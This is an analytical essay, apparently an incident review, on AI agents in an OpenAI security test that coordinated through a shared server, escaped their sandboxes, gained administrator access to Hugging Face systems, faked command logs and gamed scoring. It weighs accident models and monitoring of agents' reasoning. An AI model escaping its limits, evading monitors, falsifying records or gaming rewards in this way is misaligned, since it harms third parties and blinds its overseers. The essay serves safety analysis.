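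The attack grew out of this work. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the answer ExploitGym would accept. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that a scorer would check how they got the answer, so they looked for information about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up any such check. In STAMP's terms, the agents had a wrong process model, and much of their effort went into defeating a control that did not exist. OpenAI describes the motive more simply, as a search for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues, who read and quoted the agents' written reasoning, think understanding the scorer mattered more.

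The coordination was only partly an emergent property. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and found afterwards that some had also learned to use improvised channels during training. Single agents therefore already had the inclination to coordinate, but the division of labour arose only in the group. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making any particular one. If 1,200 agents work alone, the chance that any of them makes all three is about 1 in 800,000. If they share what they find, the group has about a 34% chance of collecting all three. Someone who tested the agents one at a time would conclude that the attack was practically impossible.

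*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) later reproduced the first step in an experiment. One line in a configuration file listing a shared board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. But none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so no agent passed a key to another. The experiment supports the claim that agents will readily talk if they find a channel, but it does not explain how talking led to an attack by hundreds of agents.

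### One assumption behind several barriers

An analyst using the Swiss Cheese Model would find many holes. The latent conditions include the impossible tasks, a login for the package server that many agents shared, and a server that did not keep its users' activity separate. The clearest active failure is the advice on 27 June to let the test continue. The software Hugging Face used to process datasets also had weaknesses.

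Several of these barriers depended on the agents being isolated from one another. Each agent had its own sandbox, but every sandbox connected to the same server. The network limits also allowed traffic to that server because agents needed it for their work. When responders found the server compromised in July, they treated the problem as a break-in and repaired the server. The incident response leaders did not know at the time how significant the agents' communication was. This is a common-cause failure, and a stronger sandbox with the same connection would have added little protection.

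The rebuild of 6 July shows the limits of repairing one hole at a time. The first known attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed, but less than two days later agents were back on the internet. Some of them came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board and internet access existed. Responders had replaced the server but kept the model, and what it had learned remained as a latent condition.

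OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Its own chronology makes this doubtful. The agents that first probed the server on 8 May and left a note on 12 May were also stuck on tasks they could not complete, and OpenAI admits it can't ensure every task in such large training runs is solvable. Removing the trigger in ExploitGym would have left other triggers in place, as Rasmussen would have expected.

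OpenAI proposes several overlapping, independent controls. It also reports from its own early experiments that the instructions and surrounding software it usually uses for public models can make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times rarer in this test. OpenAI chose not to use those safeguards in July. If a company removes one barrier to measure a dangerous ability, the remaining barriers have to be stronger than usual.

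### Which constraint had no working feedback?

A control-based analyst might state the constraint as "an agent under test must not act on any system outside its test". Between 8 and 13 July, OpenAI had no working feedback on whether the agents were obeying this constraint. Their written reasoning contained the information, and much of it was explicit. But OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning had concentrated on those that write code inside the company, not on research tests, and nobody who could stop the agents under test was reading what they wrote.

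Hugging Face had feedback because the attack was happening on its machines. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf said the security team noticed many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy, which did not look like the work of a human attacker. He also said the company switched to an open model to analyse the attack because commercial AI models refused to help, owing to their safety restrictions (ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*). Hugging Face could see the effects but did not know their source. That information was in OpenAI's records, but OpenAI was looking for effects on itself. Its process model was so wrong that it wrote its inquiry of 17 July as a possible victim.

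There was also a gap between teams. An OpenAI team had seen the message board in May, and responders saw it in June, but the leaders handling the July outage did not appreciate its significance. Security staff usually look for intruders, while alignment researchers study models that misbehave, and the board was a matter for both. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security. OpenAI now plans a single procedure to set out which teams must respond and who may stop a test.

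OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. As with Uber's simulation of its revised software, the company was testing its system on a case it already knew. The alert of 27 June is a reason for caution, because people received it, investigated and let the test continue. OpenAI has therefore added a rule that staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious warning is false. This rule matters more than the alert.

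An episode on 20 September suggests that this link was still weak. According to the complaint, as IBTimes UK describes it, OpenAI detected another escaped agent within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours until people intervened. No court has tested these allegations. If they are right, detection had become fast and the delay was now in the response. In July the agents took under 13 hours to go from controlling one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator rights across several, so a two-hour delay might have been short enough then, but a faster group of agents would leave less time to respond.

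Lemieux and Abouzeid suggest a different repair, which is to give agents an approved way out. Following the sociologist Robert Merton, they argue that people or agents improvise when they have a strong goal and no permitted way to reach it. In ExploitGym, the way out could be credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. Agents repeatedly concluded that tasks were impossible, but they told one another instead of OpenAI, for whom the reports would have been useful feedback about the test.

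### Drift, or events picked out afterwards?

Staff had signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and testing went on or resumed each time. Turner's incubation period is a closer match for this than NASA's handling of the damaged O-rings, because events that contradicted the company's belief in isolated agents accumulated without anyone connecting them. NASA's engineers examined the damage and formally accepted it, whereas OpenAI's leaders seem not to have known about the board. A claim of drift would also need an earlier, stricter period, and neither of the August reports describes one.

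Hindsight is a problem here as well. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, and its investigators picked out the early events because they knew what followed. The California complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which is too strong for a coordinated attack on this particular company. But by 5 July, responders had evidence that agents had taken over a server and were communicating through it. Even without hindsight, that was reason to ask why before testing resumed two days later.

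There is better evidence of gradual change in the model. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to it and found that the agents increasingly probed their surroundings beyond the permitted limits. Unauthorised communication stayed about as frequent overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. For example, one agent received a good score after copying the answer it was supposed to recreate. This resembles drift because each rewarded shortcut made the next more likely, although no person made the series of trade-offs that Dekker describes. OpenAI's charts cover part of one run, chosen because of the attack, so they don't show whether runs without a known incident changed in the same way.

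Incident counts are less helpful. According to IBTimes UK, California says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but had publicly reported 27. Those figures run up to the lawsuit in November, so some of the incidents came after July. A rising count could also reflect more agents or better detection.

In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson says that every major laboratory has identified the same challenge. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, described by Lemieux and Abouzeid, give this claim some support. Agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. So the behaviour is not peculiar to one company, but this doesn't show whether OpenAI's own standards had slipped.

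The outside investigators could not settle the matter, because OpenAI limited their study to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the training, the safeguards and any wider pattern. They also saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt. They write that the rebuild erased the old board, but OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, so a copy of the messages may survive. The following records would be the most useful.

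| Missing record | Evidence for drift | Evidence against drift |
|---|---|---|
| Every alert about agents in tests, including harmless ones, with the decision and the reasons | Staff stopped tests over weaker signs in earlier months | Staff had always let tests continue after similar signs |
| Approvals to start or resume tests, including the one on 7 July | Approvers asked for less evidence over time | The evidence required stayed the same |
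| Dates when agents gained access to shared services, and what monitoring covered them | Access widened while monitoring stayed the same or shrank | The gap existed from the beginning |
| Rates of forbidden behaviour in all training runs, measured in the same way | Rates rose from one model to the next and staff accepted the higher level | The behaviour appeared suddenly in one model |
| The old message board | Months of growing coordination that staff could have seen | A few scattered notes until late June |

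The first row matters most because only a full list of alerts can show whether the May and June warnings looked unusual at the time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask a question similar to the fourth row, namely whether the behaviour came from particular training runs and whether it appeared suddenly.

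### Parts that search for holes

All three models are hard to apply to systems whose parts pursue goals and organise themselves. In Reason's Swiss Cheese model, the holes line up by chance, but these agents searched for holes, told each other where they were and kept trying. Agents may therefore find within hours a fault that an ordinary program would meet once in ten years, and a barrier's past record is a poor guide to how well it will hold. OpenAI's plan to have its own agents attack its defences regularly is sensible, provided the company tests groups of agents as well as single ones.

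Drift-based models were made for people who adapt over months or years. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents were posting there. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began quickly joined it, although many wrote that it was outside their task or unethical. An annual audit can't keep up with changes that fast. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) uses the incident as a worked example of another approach, a branch of mathematics that models how each member of a crowd responds to what the others are doing on average.

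STAMP works somewhat better here, because an analyst can treat the agents as controllers. But the agents built their own control structure, with a coordinator, assignments and reports, underneath the one OpenAI had designed. Nobody could have drawn that structure in advance, and 1,200 agents form about 719,000 possible pairs. It would be more practical to constrain the channels, so that no agent can write anything another agent can read except through a tool that OpenAI monitors. Engineers could check that constraint before a test. The AI version of STAMP by Barrett and colleagues left out groups of agents, so it offers little help with the rest of the problem.

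The agents also tried to corrupt the feedback. They developed a way to make the record show one command while a different one ran, and Wijk and colleagues found this method used in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases they found were small trials, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. They depended on AI to read the enormous transcripts, and the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two that had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied, but doubted they would have noticed if it had.

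The agents' written reasoning was more reliable as feedback, because they showed little sign of disguising it. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on that reasoning. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which penalising models for what they wrote in their reasoning made it harder to monitor. OpenAI's new alarms depend heavily on this reasoning, and the company could lose it as a source of feedback by penalising models for reasoning that sets off the alarms.
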